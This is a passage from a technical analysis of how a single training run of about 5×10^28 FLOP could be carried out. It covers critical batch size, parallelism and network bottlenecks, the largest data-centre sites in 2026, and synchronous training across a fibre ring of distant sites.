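A better optimizer does not remove the limit. In an older example, researchers used an optimizer called LAMB to train the language model BERT with batches of about 4 million tokens, which cut training from three days to 76 minutes. They saw no further speedup when they raised the batch size from 8 million to 17 million tokens. Bergsma and colleagues calculate a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for that run, which matches the point where the gains stopped.

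Methods that measure the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient might allow much larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that these methods will become practical for the largest runs, because measuring the curvature accurately takes a lot of computation and the estimates can be unstable.

### How long each step can take

Epoch AI uses the tokens^0.462 rule for the reference run. At 1.1 billion tokens per step, training on 2,000 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 million steps, or 4.8 seconds per step in a 100-day run. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used batches of up to 63 million tokens. At that size, the reference run would take about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each.

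DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, for which the same rule gives a critical batch size of about 120 million tokens. Its batch size of 63 million was therefore a cautious choice for a much smaller dataset, and does not show where the limit is. Developers also start with smaller batches and increase them during training, but most of the run uses the largest size.

Epoch AI's calculation leaves out the extra data that a large batch requires. The table's estimates of this extra data combine the two formulas from Bergsma and colleagues. The last column shows how many tokens would give the same result at the most data-efficient batch size.

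| Tokens per step | Steps | Time per step | Tokens per rack per step | Equivalent training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 million | 32 million | 0.27 seconds | 1,200 | 1,900 trillion |
| 300 million | 6.7 million | 1.3 seconds | 5,900 | 1,500 trillion |
| 1.1 billion | 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds | 22,000 | 800 trillion |

On these figures, a run with 1.1-billion-token batches would get only about 40% of the possible value from its data. The run would still be useful, because the model would have the equivalent of 200 tokens per active parameter, ten times the usual rule of thumb. To get the full value of 2,000 trillion tokens at the same batch size, the developer would need about 4,000 trillion tokens and 200 days.

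The formulas from Bergsma and colleagues imply that a batch of 600 million tokens would waste about 40% of the reference run's compute, which may be too pessimistic. Schaipp finds that batch sizes within a range of about a factor of four around the optimum waste at most 5%. If that holds for the reference run, the same batch would waste about 5%. A developer would want to settle this disagreement with smaller experiments first. Until then, a batch of 300 million to 1.1 billion tokens seems reasonable, which allows between 1.3 and 4.8 seconds per step.

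Using more chips for a larger run would not shorten the steps much. Suppose a consolidator used all of the world's 40 million H100e for a run of 2×10^29 FLOP and split the extra compute equally between a larger model and more data. The dataset would double, but the critical batch size would also grow by about 40%, so the run would take about 2.6 million steps and still have 3.3 seconds for each.

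### A simplified model of a giant cluster

Whether the chips can finish a step in that time depends on how much data they have to move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built the most detailed public model of this problem. They represent a language model as a stack of blocks, each with two large matrix multiplications, because such multiplications account for most of the arithmetic. In their mixture-of-experts version, each block has several experts and each token goes to only one.

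They then calculate the network traffic that each kind of parallelism creates. In the table, n is the number of parts a method divides the work into, P is the total number of parameters, b is the number of tokens in the batch, and L is the number of blocks. The matrices have two widths, d between blocks and f inside a block.

| Method | Numbers received across the cluster per step | What limits it |
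|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2P(n − 1) | Every copy must exchange a full gradient, however small the batch |
| Tensor parallelism | About 8bL√(dfn) for large n | Chips must exchange results within every block |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2bd(n − 1) | Chips wait while the pipeline fills and empties |
| Expert parallelism | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n | Tokens must travel to the right expert at each block |

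A larger batch reduces the load on the network because the copies of the model exchange data less often. By the data-parallel formula, each copy of the reference run's 72-trillion-parameter model receives about 144 trillion numbers per step, or 288 terabytes at two bytes each. With DeepSeek-V3's batch size, this exchange would happen 18 times as often as with batches of 1.1 billion tokens.

Pipeline parallelism sends less data but can leave chips idle. If a batch passes through an eight-stage pipeline in eight pieces, each chip is idle 47% of the time. Cutting the batch into 56 pieces reduces this to 11%. Newer schedules can fill the idle time with other parts of the gradient calculation, but they still need about twice as many pieces as stages.

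Large runs combine these methods because doing so multiplies the number of chips they can use but only adds together the traffic from each method. The training run for Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Splitting the work among that many chips by one method alone would have required much more communication.

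### Why efficiency falls near 10^28 FLOP

Chips also have to move data internally. An H100 can perform about 10^15 multiply-add operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, but can read only 3.35×10^12 bytes per second from its main memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it must perform about 300 operations for every byte it moves, a ratio called arithmetic intensity. Multiplying two square matrices reaches this ratio when each has about 900 rows and columns. With smaller matrices, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory.

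In larger runs, each chip has less work per step, so it works on smaller matrices and has to exchange results with other chips more often. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run with 1,000 times the compute has about 32 times as many parameters. If the batch grows as compute^(1/6), it becomes about three times larger, so each step contains 100 times as much arithmetic. But finishing in the same number of days takes 1,000 times as many chips, so each chip does only a tenth as much work per step.

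Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on three generations of Nvidia hardware, choosing the fastest mix of parallelism for each run. Utilization fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when runs reached a size between 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP, and their best guess for that point was 2×10^28.

Utilization declines gradually past this threshold. When network bandwidth is the limit, adding chips still speeds up a run, but each added chip helps less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips would make the run about 60% to 70% faster instead of twice as fast.

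### The latency limit near 10^31 FLOP

Latency imposes a firmer limit because each message and each matrix multiplication takes some minimum time, no matter how many chips the developer has. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100. They allow another 4.5 microseconds for communication, for a total of 9.

Each block does two multiplications in sequence when the model makes its prediction, and another two in sequence when it computes the gradient. A step through L blocks therefore takes at least 4 × L × 9 microseconds. A model with P parameters and 20 tokens per parameter needs 20P/b steps, so the largest model that fits in a given time is

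P = training time × b / (80 × L × 9 microseconds)

With 100 blocks, batches of 4 million tokens and three months, this gives about 400 trillion parameters and 2×10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* says that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

The reference run is far from this limit. Judging by the models behind the 20-token rule, a 72-trillion-parameter model might have nearly 500 layers, so each step would take at least about 18 milliseconds. Even the 0.27-second steps are 15 times longer than that. If latency were the only limit, the run could finish in about nine hours with 1.1-billion-token batches, but no one has enough chips to approach that speed.

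### Where the reference run stands

At 4.8×10^28 FLOP, the reference run is more than twice the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall. It is also harder than their standard case because it trains on more tokens. A dense model with the usual 20 tokens per parameter would use the same compute on about 400 trillion tokens, a fifth as many as the reference run, so the reference run takes five times as many steps at any given batch size. With the 31 million tokens per step that their rule gives for a dense model, it would have to complete a step every 0.13 seconds.

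Larger batches would help most. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the efficient size of a run grows with the square of batch size divided by the number of blocks, so a batch ten times as large allows a run 100 times as large. Epoch AI calculates that the rule from Zhang and colleagues would raise the threshold to about 3×10^30 FLOP, 60 times the size of the reference run. DeepSeek's rule, under which batch size grows faster, would raise it to about 3×10^33, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

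The same formula favors wide models with few layers. Halving the number of blocks quadruples the efficient size of the run, and wider layers give tensor parallelism larger matrices to divide. However, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much making a model shallower reduces its quality. They took their rule for depth from other researchers' models, and those researchers had not tested whether that depth was best.

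The newer NVL72 rack joins 72 chips with fast links, compared with eight in the H100 machines that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated. Their simplified formula gives a threshold of about 2×10^28 FLOP for the H100 machines, assuming 100 blocks and batches of 4 million tokens. With Epoch AI's figures for an NVL72 rack, the formula gives about 2×10^29 FLOP if both the arithmetic and the communication use 16-bit numbers. The reference run would then be well within the efficient range.

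That result is fragile because the formula depends on the fourth power of the ratio between arithmetic speed and network speed. If the racks use 8-bit arithmetic but still store and exchange 16-bit numbers, the threshold drops to about 1.4×10^28. Racks alone may then not be enough, but a batch of several hundred million tokens would still leave a wide margin.

### What the model leaves out

Most of the omissions make a large run look easier than it would be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips never fail and that every expert receives the same number of tokens. They also leave out part of the computation that relates the words in a text to one another. Sending each token to several experts, as many current models do, would add traffic that they do not count separately.

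Their treatment of mixtures of experts is especially uncertain. In the simplified formula, dividing a model into more experts lowers the efficient size of a run unless the batch can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of experts. Their baseline assumes the batch can grow at exactly that rate, without direct evidence. Bergsma and colleagues did not test mixtures of experts, so the 1.1-billion-token estimate also lacks direct evidence for these models.

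Large runs look harder mainly because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch size grows slowly, but the later measurements suggest that it grows much faster. They also assume that all copies of the model synchronize at every step, whereas some newer training methods synchronize less often.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume identical machines and largely ignore the layout of the network in their model. Existing chips are in separate buildings with whatever connections their owners installed, so a consolidator would also have to complete every exchange of data over those connections within training steps of a few seconds.

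## Building the largest cluster on one site

Training steps of one to five seconds are easiest to achieve when all the chips are close together on a network built for training. A consolidator with a free choice would therefore put the whole run on one site. The site would need a network that can connect millions of chips and enough power to run them.

### The levels of a cluster's network

A training cluster has several levels of connection, each slower than the one inside it. The table shows how much data one GPU can receive per second at each level, for the two Nvidia chips that make up most of the stock.

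| Level | What it joins | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A GPU and its own memory | 3,350 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Scale-up domain | 8 GPUs in a server (H100) or 72 in a rack (B200) | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Network between racks | GPUs in one building, or part of one | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Link between buildings | Neighboring buildings | 18 GB/s | 36 GB/s |

The last row assumes that every GPU sends at once and that the links between buildings have the same relative capacity as those in Meta's network, which *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes. Latency also rises with distance. In Meta's network, a message to another rack takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, a message to another zone of the building takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long.

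Engineers match each kind of parallelism to a level of the network. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so it stays within the scale-up domain. Pipeline and expert parallelism can use the network between racks. Data parallelism moves the most data at once, but the chips can send much of it while they are still calculating, so it can use the slowest links.

Suppose that in the reference run, 100 NVL72 racks, or 7,200 GPUs, hold one copy of the model. They have about 1.4 petabytes of memory, enough for the parameters, gradients and optimizer records at about 16 bytes per parameter. Each copy receives 288 terabytes of gradient data per step, or 40 gigabytes per GPU. Receiving it takes 0.4 seconds at 100 GB/s and about 1.1 seconds at 36 GB/s. Both times fit within steps of 1.3 to 4.8 seconds, although the shorter steps leave little room for other traffic on the same links.

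### How many chips a switched network can join

Most GPU clusters use a Clos network, which connects the chips through tiers of switches. The network is non-blocking if every chip can send at full speed at the same time, whichever chip it sends to. The number of ports on each switch, k, limits the size of a non-blocking network.

In a two-tier network of switches with k ports each, each lower switch connects half its ports to chips and half to upper switches. Each upper switch needs a link to every lower switch, so there can be at most k lower switches. With k/2 chips on each, the network can connect up to k²/2 chips.

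A third tier joins several of these groups. Each group's upper switches now use half their ports to reach the top tier, which leaves ports for only k/2 lower switches. With k/2 chips on each lower switch, a group has k²/4 chips. Each top switch can connect to k groups, for a total of k³/4 chips. Every further tier multiplies the limit by k/2.

| Ports per switch | Two tiers | Three tiers | Four tiers |
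|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 2.1 million |
| 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 | 34 million |
| 512 | 131,072 | 34 million | Far more than exist |

A common switch today carries 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), the speed of a B200's network card. Three tiers of these switches can connect fewer than 100,000 GPUs. Newer switches with twice the capacity have 128 of these ports.

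### What it costs to go further

A non-blocking network with three tiers needs 5/k switches and three links per chip, and one with four tiers needs 7/k switches and four links per chip. The fourth tier adds 40% more switches and a third more links. If each switch draws about one kilowatt and the transceiver at each end of a link draws about 15 watts, the fourth tier adds about 60 watts per chip, or roughly 2% of the reference run's power.

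The loss of speed is small, although the longest path grows from five switches to seven. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, measured a latency of 5.1 microseconds through one switch and 6.5 through three on one of their clusters, so two more switches add about 1.4 microseconds.

OpenAI and Microsoft avoid the extra tiers in their largest training clusters by building parallel networks, called planes. A network card can split its 800 Gb/s into eight ports of 100 Gb/s, each connected to a separate plane. At 100 Gb/s per port, the same switch has 512 ports, so two tiers can join 131,072 GPUs. Araujo and colleagues calculate that this design needs two-thirds of the optical parts and three-fifths of the switches of a three-tier network.

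Planes work well only if traffic is spread evenly across them. OpenAI and its partners wrote a new protocol, MRC, that sends successive packets along many paths and stops using a failed path within tens of microseconds. It runs on recent network cards from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so older servers would probably need new cards.

Meta instead saves money by giving the upper tiers less capacity. Its network for Llama 3 had one-seventh of full capacity between zones. Si and colleagues report that Meta raised this to 1/2.8 for larger clusters and uses the same ratio for links between buildings. In the example above, a one-seventh ratio would lengthen the gradient exchange to 2.8 seconds, longer than the shortest steps.

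Switches alone do not rule out a single network for the reference run. A three-tier network with eight planes could connect the run's 3.7 million GPUs using about 290,000 switches. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit of 16 million endpoints for a three-tier network with planes, which is still more than enough.

### Google's torus

Google connects its TPUs in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined so that each chip has direct links to two neighbors in each dimension. The largest pods are three-dimensional tori built from 64-chip cubes. Optical circuit switches connect the cubes, using small mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another. Operators can use the switches to divide a pod into smaller tori or replace a broken cube without moving cables.

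A pod of Ironwood, Google's 2025 TPU, has up to 9,216 chips, compared with 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack. A full pod has about 1.8 petabytes of memory, enough for a complete copy of the reference model. A consolidator could therefore leave each pod as it is and exchange gradients between pods over Google's ordinary data center network.

A torus is weaker at some kinds of traffic because messages must pass through many chips. McClure, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs mathematically in *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance*. At current link speeds, the Clos network was faster at all-reduce for most group sizes, and at the exchange used in expert parallelism for groups of more than about 50 chips. The torus was always faster when every chip collected data from all the others, because each chip has six links instead of one. The calculation leaves out network queues and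 cost differences, so it does not show which design gives more training for the money.

### The largest sites in 2026

The five largest AI sites in late November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates, were:

| Site | Owner and main user | Chips | H100e | Power of the computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | Nvidia | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | Nvidia | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
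| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Mostly Nvidia | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft, for itself and OpenAI | Nvidia | 769,000 | 636 MW |

Colossus 2 has nearly 4% of the world's operating AI compute. Alone, at 30% utilization, it could deliver about 7.6×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, some 15 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The reference run would take it about 21 months.

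Even this assumes that all of Colossus 2 works as one cluster. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them. Several companies also share some of the largest sites, including Colossus 2.

The largest runs that operators have described in detail are much smaller than these sites. Araujo and colleagues report a pretraining job on 75,000 GPUs. Meta designed its system for just over 100,000, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), also from Meta, says a cluster that size has to occupy several buildings. The reference run would use about 37 times as many GPUs as such a cluster. Companies may have done larger runs without publishing the details.

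Some engineers doubt that such clusters are worth building. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, argues that developers gain more from better methods than from giant models, and that companies are finishing the largest sites mainly because they have already spent so much on them. He helped design Microsoft's training clusters, so he knows the practical difficulties. But his evidence about current practice comes from only about two dozen training runs. He also thinks large clusters are useful for finishing ordinary runs in days instead of weeks.

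### How inference clusters differ

A cluster built for training can switch to inference without new hardware, as Colossus 1 did when Anthropic rented it. Switching a cluster from inference to training is harder if the owner saved money on the network.

The number of network ports per chip matters most. In Colossus 1, each GPU has its own network card, and ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, counted nine 400 Gb/s links on each eight-GPU server. An inference server that runs a whole model on its own chips can work with a single link. If eight GPUs share one 400 Gb/s link, each gets 50 Gb/s, an eighth of the bandwidth per GPU in Colossus 1, and a gradient exchange takes eight times as long.

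Newer inference fleets may be easier to convert to training. The largest models no longer fit in one server, so operators spread them over several. Si and colleagues describe inference that sends a few megabytes at a time between machines. Cloud companies also like to buy racks they can rent out for either training or inference. No public survey shows what share of inference chips have a full training network, but it is probably higher among Blackwells than among older chips.

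The upper tiers of an inference network can have limited bandwidth because customers' requests rarely need more than a few racks. A training job spread across many racks would then have fast links within each group of racks and slow links between groups. Some training clusters also have networks that suit only certain jobs. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a network that connects matching GPUs in different servers and uses fewer switches than a full Clos network, but loses some speed unless engineers arrange the job to fit it.

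Training clusters also need different storage from inference clusters. An inference server loads a model and then mostly reads users' requests, while a training cluster has to save its state regularly, and each save for the reference run is about a petabyte. The AMD cluster has a separate storage network of about 200 Gb/s per server so that saves do not interrupt the exchange of gradients. At that rate, the 900 eight-GPU servers needed for 7,200 GPUs could send a petabyte in under a minute, if the storage system could accept it that quickly.

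Synchronous training also puts more strain on the power supply, since all the chips run at high load at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average. Araujo and colleagues increase the load gradually when they start a large job to avoid destabilizing the grid, and a site that has been running steady inference might need similar precautions.

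### What a refit takes

To turn an inference cluster into a training cluster, the owner may need to add network cards, switches, transceivers, fiber and storage. A two-tier, multi-plane network for 100,000 GPUs needs about 4,700 switches and 200,000 links at 800 Gb/s. If the servers have no room for more cards, the owner may have to replace the servers.

Khashab and colleagues consider the network perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to get running after installation, because it has hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables and a noticeable share are faulty. Dust from construction can make a link fail or work only intermittently. In a refit, technicians would also work around live equipment, and Araujo and colleagues note that repairing one link can disturb its neighbors.

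xAI's Colossus 1, the fastest well-known construction project, gives an idea of the time needed. According to Nvidia figures that Lockwood reports, xAI built it in 122 days and began training 19 days after the first rack arrived. It was a new installation with a single design and all the parts on order. The refit estimates below assume parts are available, which might not be true if a consolidator wanted them for many sites at once.

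| Starting point | Work needed | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| A working training cluster | Tests and new software settings | Days to 2 weeks |
| Several training clusters on one campus | Switches and fiber between buildings | 1–3 months |
| Inference servers with a card for each GPU | More switches and links in the upper tiers, more storage | 2–4 months |
| Inference servers with one or two cards | New cards or servers, and a new network | 4–8 months, if possible at all |

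A refit also takes chips out of service for at least part of this time. For the last group, the lost work could exceed what the chips contribute to a 100-day run.

### Moving the racks to one place

A consolidator could instead move chips from many sites to one. The reference run's 51,000 racks weigh about 1.4 tonnes each. At ten racks per truck, they would fill roughly 5,000 trucks, which the freight industry could handle within weeks.

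Power would take much longer. The run needs about 10 gigawatts, close to New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts and about eight times what the equipment at Colossus 2 uses. No site has that much to spare. Even for its existing plans, SpaceX is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). Epoch AI's cost model puts buildings, land and utilities at about $12 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a site for the whole run would cost around $100 billion, which is more than the rent for the chips and doesn't include moving them.

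Existing buildings may also have the wrong cooling. An NVL72 rack uses about 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Many older data centers use air cooling, including the site of Microsoft's largest training cluster in 2024, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024). Liquid-cooled racks also have to be drained before a move and checked for leaks afterwards. Some Hopper machines raise the same problem. Colossus 1 holds its H100s in liquid-cooled racks of 64, according to Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* (2024).

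There seems to be no public figure for how many chips break when owners move installed racks. Patel and colleagues explain that GPUs fail most often early and late in their lives, and that careful operators run long tests on a new cluster at high and changing temperatures before using it. A moved cluster would need similar tests because transport can loosen connectors and reconnecting the fiber can introduce dust.

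The growth of Colossus 2 suggests how quickly one site can add chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, it grew from about 560,000 H100e in April 2026 to 1,475,000 in late November, or roughly 120,000 a month. At that rate, adding the 8 million more needed for the reference run would take more than five years. Faster construction also helps only up to a point. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data center construction, found that xAI had installed about 200 megawatts of cooling within six months of starting Colossus 2, a step that took 15 months at Abilene, but the reference run needs 50 times that much power.

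Moving racks could still make sense on a small scale, for example to fill a finished hall whose chips are late. Dismantling, transport, installation and testing would probably take two to four months. A rack that is out of service for three months loses almost as much computing time as it would contribute to the whole run. Buying unsold servers would avoid that loss.

A consolidator who waits for bigger sites will wait a long time. The record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, a site with 10 million H100e would appear around the middle of 2028. Epoch AI's projections for individual sites are lower, with the largest reaching 3.5 to 3.7 million H100e around the end of 2027.

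### How much of the stock is on large sites

The reference run therefore has to use many sites. A site is useful only if it can hold at least one full copy of the model, because the heaviest traffic is within a copy. The 100 racks in the earlier example equal about 18,000 H100e. Larger sites are better because several copies can exchange gradients locally before anything leaves the site.

The table combines Epoch AI's November figures for the five largest sites with its earlier estimates and projections for the others. It leaves out a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which Epoch AI had expected to reach almost a million H100e in mid-November but which is not in the latest top five.

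| Size of site | Number of sites | Total H100e | Share of the operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 500,000 H100e | 6 | 5.4 million | 13% |
| At least 200,000 H100e | 20 | 9.2 million | 23% |
| At least 100,000 H100e | 33 or more | 11 million or more | 28% or more |
| All 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks | 99 | about 18 million | 46% (30–79%) |

The share in the last row comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which also warns that the database misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Such a site can hold up to about 100,000 H100e, enough for several copies of the model. So at least half of the world's chips are probably on sites large enough to be useful.

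China has fewer large sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has roughly 100,000 H100e, about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, and that Alibaba's in Zhangbei has about 130,000 H100e. A Chinese consolidator would need to join at least 15 sites of that size to match Colossus 2 and the older Colossus 1 nearby.

Some large sites are close enough together to work almost as a single site. Google has three campuses about 15 miles apart around Omaha, Nebraska, and another about 50 miles away in Lincoln. The four campuses together have about 510,000 H100e, as much as the sixth-largest site in the world. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google was upgrading them with high-bandwidth fiber.

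## Linking distant sites that update the model at every step

Google's Omaha campuses are close together, but most of the large sites a consolidator would need are hundreds of kilometers apart. The simplest way to use them together is data parallelism, in which each site processes a share of the batch proportional to its computing power. Apart from rounding differences, this produces the same model as a single site would, so distance slows training but doesn't make the model worse.

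Each site adds up its own gradients before exchanging them with other sites, which reduces the data sent between sites. Nvidia calls this method hierarchical all-reduce. The chips within a site first combine their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for one slice of the model. The chips then exchange these slices with their counterparts at other sites, and finally share the results within their own site. In the reference run, each site would have about 22 copies of the model on average but would send out only one combined gradient.

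### A ring of 23 sites

In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI designed a network for the reference run. It chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each plant and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber connecting the data centers.

The sites divide the gradient into 23 pieces, and each site, called the home site for its piece, completes the sum for one of them. Partial sums for a piece travel around the ring toward its home site from both directions, and every site on the way adds its own numbers. The home site completes the total and sends it back both ways. Each piece therefore travels about half the ring to its home site and half the ring back, and each link carries nearly one full gradient in each direction.

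The time for an exchange has two parts:

- **Propagation.** Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer in glass fiber, so 4,800 km takes 24 milliseconds. Switches add about 28 microseconds per site, which is negligible.
- **Transmission.** The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.15 petabits. A link that carries 6 petabits per second (Pb/s) needs about 190 milliseconds for this.

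Epoch AI rounds the total time for the exchange to 220 milliseconds. Each step lasts 4.8 seconds at the largest batch size discussed earlier, so the exchange adds less than 5% to training time even if the chips sit idle during it. A 100-day run would take at most 105 days. With batches of 300 million tokens, each step lasts only 1.3 seconds, and the same exchange would add about 17%.

Epoch AI's route length is reasonable, but its propagation delay is probably too low. Straight lines between neighboring plants add up to about 3,900 km, and Epoch AI's figure is nearly a quarter longer, which allows for detours. In Nvidia's test between two sites about 1,000 km apart, a round trip took 21 milliseconds, twice what Epoch AI's formula gives. Doubling the delay on the ring brings the exchange to about 240 milliseconds, which is still 5% of the step.

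*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), from the fiber maker Corning, reports that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce GPU utilization. Its simulations cover models of 13 and 175 billion parameters on up to 8,192 GPUs. The reference model is at least 400 times larger and has long steps, so a few milliseconds matter much less. Corning also simulated hollow-core fiber, in which light travels through air and arrives about a third sooner. Using this fiber on the ring would save only 8 milliseconds per step.

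Broken cables are a more serious problem. According to Converge Digest, Microsoft network engineer Yawei Yin told an industry meeting in 2026 that damage to long-distance fiber is inevitable, and showed examples caused by excavators, landslides, rodents and bullets. Synchronous training handles such interruptions badly. A ring can keep working after one cut, because the remaining links still connect all the sites in a line and each link carries only about 5% more data. A second cut before the first is repaired would split the run in two.

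### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million. About $290 million of that is for the cable, which costs about $53,000 per kilometer to bury, plus $6,700 per kilometer for the 120 pairs of fibers inside it. The other $120 million buys around 240 switches for each site.

This estimate leaves out the most expensive part, the transceivers that send light over long distances. With transceivers that each carry 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), a 6 Pb/s link needs 7,500 at each end, and the whole ring needs 345,000. At an assumed $10,000 each, they add $3.5 billion.

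Amplifiers would also cost more than Epoch AI expects. In its notes, Epoch AI budgets $500 to $1,000 per kilometer for them. Long routes need amplifiers every 60 to 100 km, according to Patel and colleagues, so that budget provides at most $100,000 for a station that has to amplify the light in 120 pairs of fibers.

The network would therefore cost around $4 billion, about ten times the published figure. This hardly changes Epoch AI's conclusion, because the data centers and racks in its example cost about $240 billion. For a consolidator, the number of transceivers may matter more than their price.

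### What companies have already done

Google has trained its main models across data centers since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra synchronously on TPU pods in several data centers. The heavy traffic within each copy of the model stayed inside a pod, and the pods exchanged only gradients. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google used the same approach for a later model, with several pods of 8,960 chips each.

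The chips spent 93.4% of the Gemini 2.5 run computing, although that figure may include short waits within a step. Google attributes the rest to hardware failures and recovery from them, not to distance. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a similar measure of 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Google has not published the distances, but Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 pods were in two to four neighboring buildings, so these runs may be weak evidence about links of 1,000 km.

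Nvidia's test gives the clearest figures for a long link. In 2025 it trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs split equally between Oracle data centers in Chicago and in Ashburn, Virginia. Training ran at over 96% of the speed of the same number of GPUs at one site, and utilization fell only from 51% to 49%. But the reference run has about 1,200 times as many GPUs, and its gradient is about 210 times larger. Nvidia also does not give the link's bandwidth, so the test shows that training can tolerate the delay over this distance but not how much bandwidth it needs.

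Lockwood notes that OpenAI has confirmed it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. The company has not said how far apart the clusters were or how much using several of them slowed training.

Microsoft has built the most ambitious link, a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Microsoft announced a month later that the network connected the two sites, though the Wisconsin site was still under construction. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that Microsoft finished the first data center there in June 2026. There seems to be no published efficiency figure for a training run across the two sites.

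Google has announced still larger systems. In April 2026, Vahdat and Lohmeyer wrote in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that the company can join more than a million of its newest TPUs, or 960,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, across several sites in one training cluster. These figures are design limits, not results from a run of that size, but they suggest that Google expects customers to want synchronous clusters with about a quarter as many chips as the reference run.

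### The same run over existing links

Anyone consolidating compute quickly would have to start with the links that already exist. The best public figure is from May 2025, when Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie said that the company's AI network supports up to 400 terabits per second (Tb/s). He did not say whether this is the capacity of each link or of the whole network. Epoch AI's design needs 6 petabits per second (Pb/s) on every link, which is 15 times Guthrie's figure and more than the roughly 4 Pb/s that Microsoft gave in late 2025 as the capacity of its entire long-distance cloud network.

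The table assumes every link on the ring has the stated speed in each direction. The third column applies when the chips sit idle during the exchange, and the last column applies when the exchange happens entirely while the chips are calculating.

| Speed of each link | Time per exchange | Length of the run, no overlap | Length of the run, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Pb/s (Epoch AI's design) | 0.22 seconds | 105 days | 100 days |
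| 1 Pb/s | 1.2 seconds | 125 days | 100 days |
| 400 Tb/s (Microsoft's stated figure) | 2.9 seconds | 160 days | 100 days |
| 200 Tb/s (all of MAREA, a transatlantic cable) | 5.8 seconds | 220 days | 120 days |
| 3.2 Tb/s (eight leased 400 Gb/s lines) | 6 minutes | 21 years | 21 years |
| 400 Gb/s (one leased line) | 48 minutes | 160 years | 160 years |

Synchronous training is possible but slow at 400 Tb/s. If communication fully overlaps with computation, a link needs at least 240 Tb/s to avoid slowing the run. Ordinary leased lines are too slow, and one anywhere on the ring would delay every site. A consolidator would do better to leave a poorly connected site, even a large one, out of the synchronous run.

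### How much of the exchange can overlap

Chips compute the gradient layer by layer, starting with the last layer, so a site can send the later layers' gradients while still working on the earlier ones. It can also begin the next step with the first layers before receiving the gradient totals for the later layers. Nvidia's software divides the traffic into chunks to make this possible.

Full overlap is difficult, however, because a site usually processes its share of the batch in several pieces and adds up their gradients, and the sum becomes final only during the last piece. If a site works through eight pieces one after another, about 0.6 seconds of each exchange can overlap with computing, and the run at 400 Tb/s takes 148 days. Sending the gradients after every piece would let communication overlap with the earlier pieces too, but it would multiply the traffic by eight.

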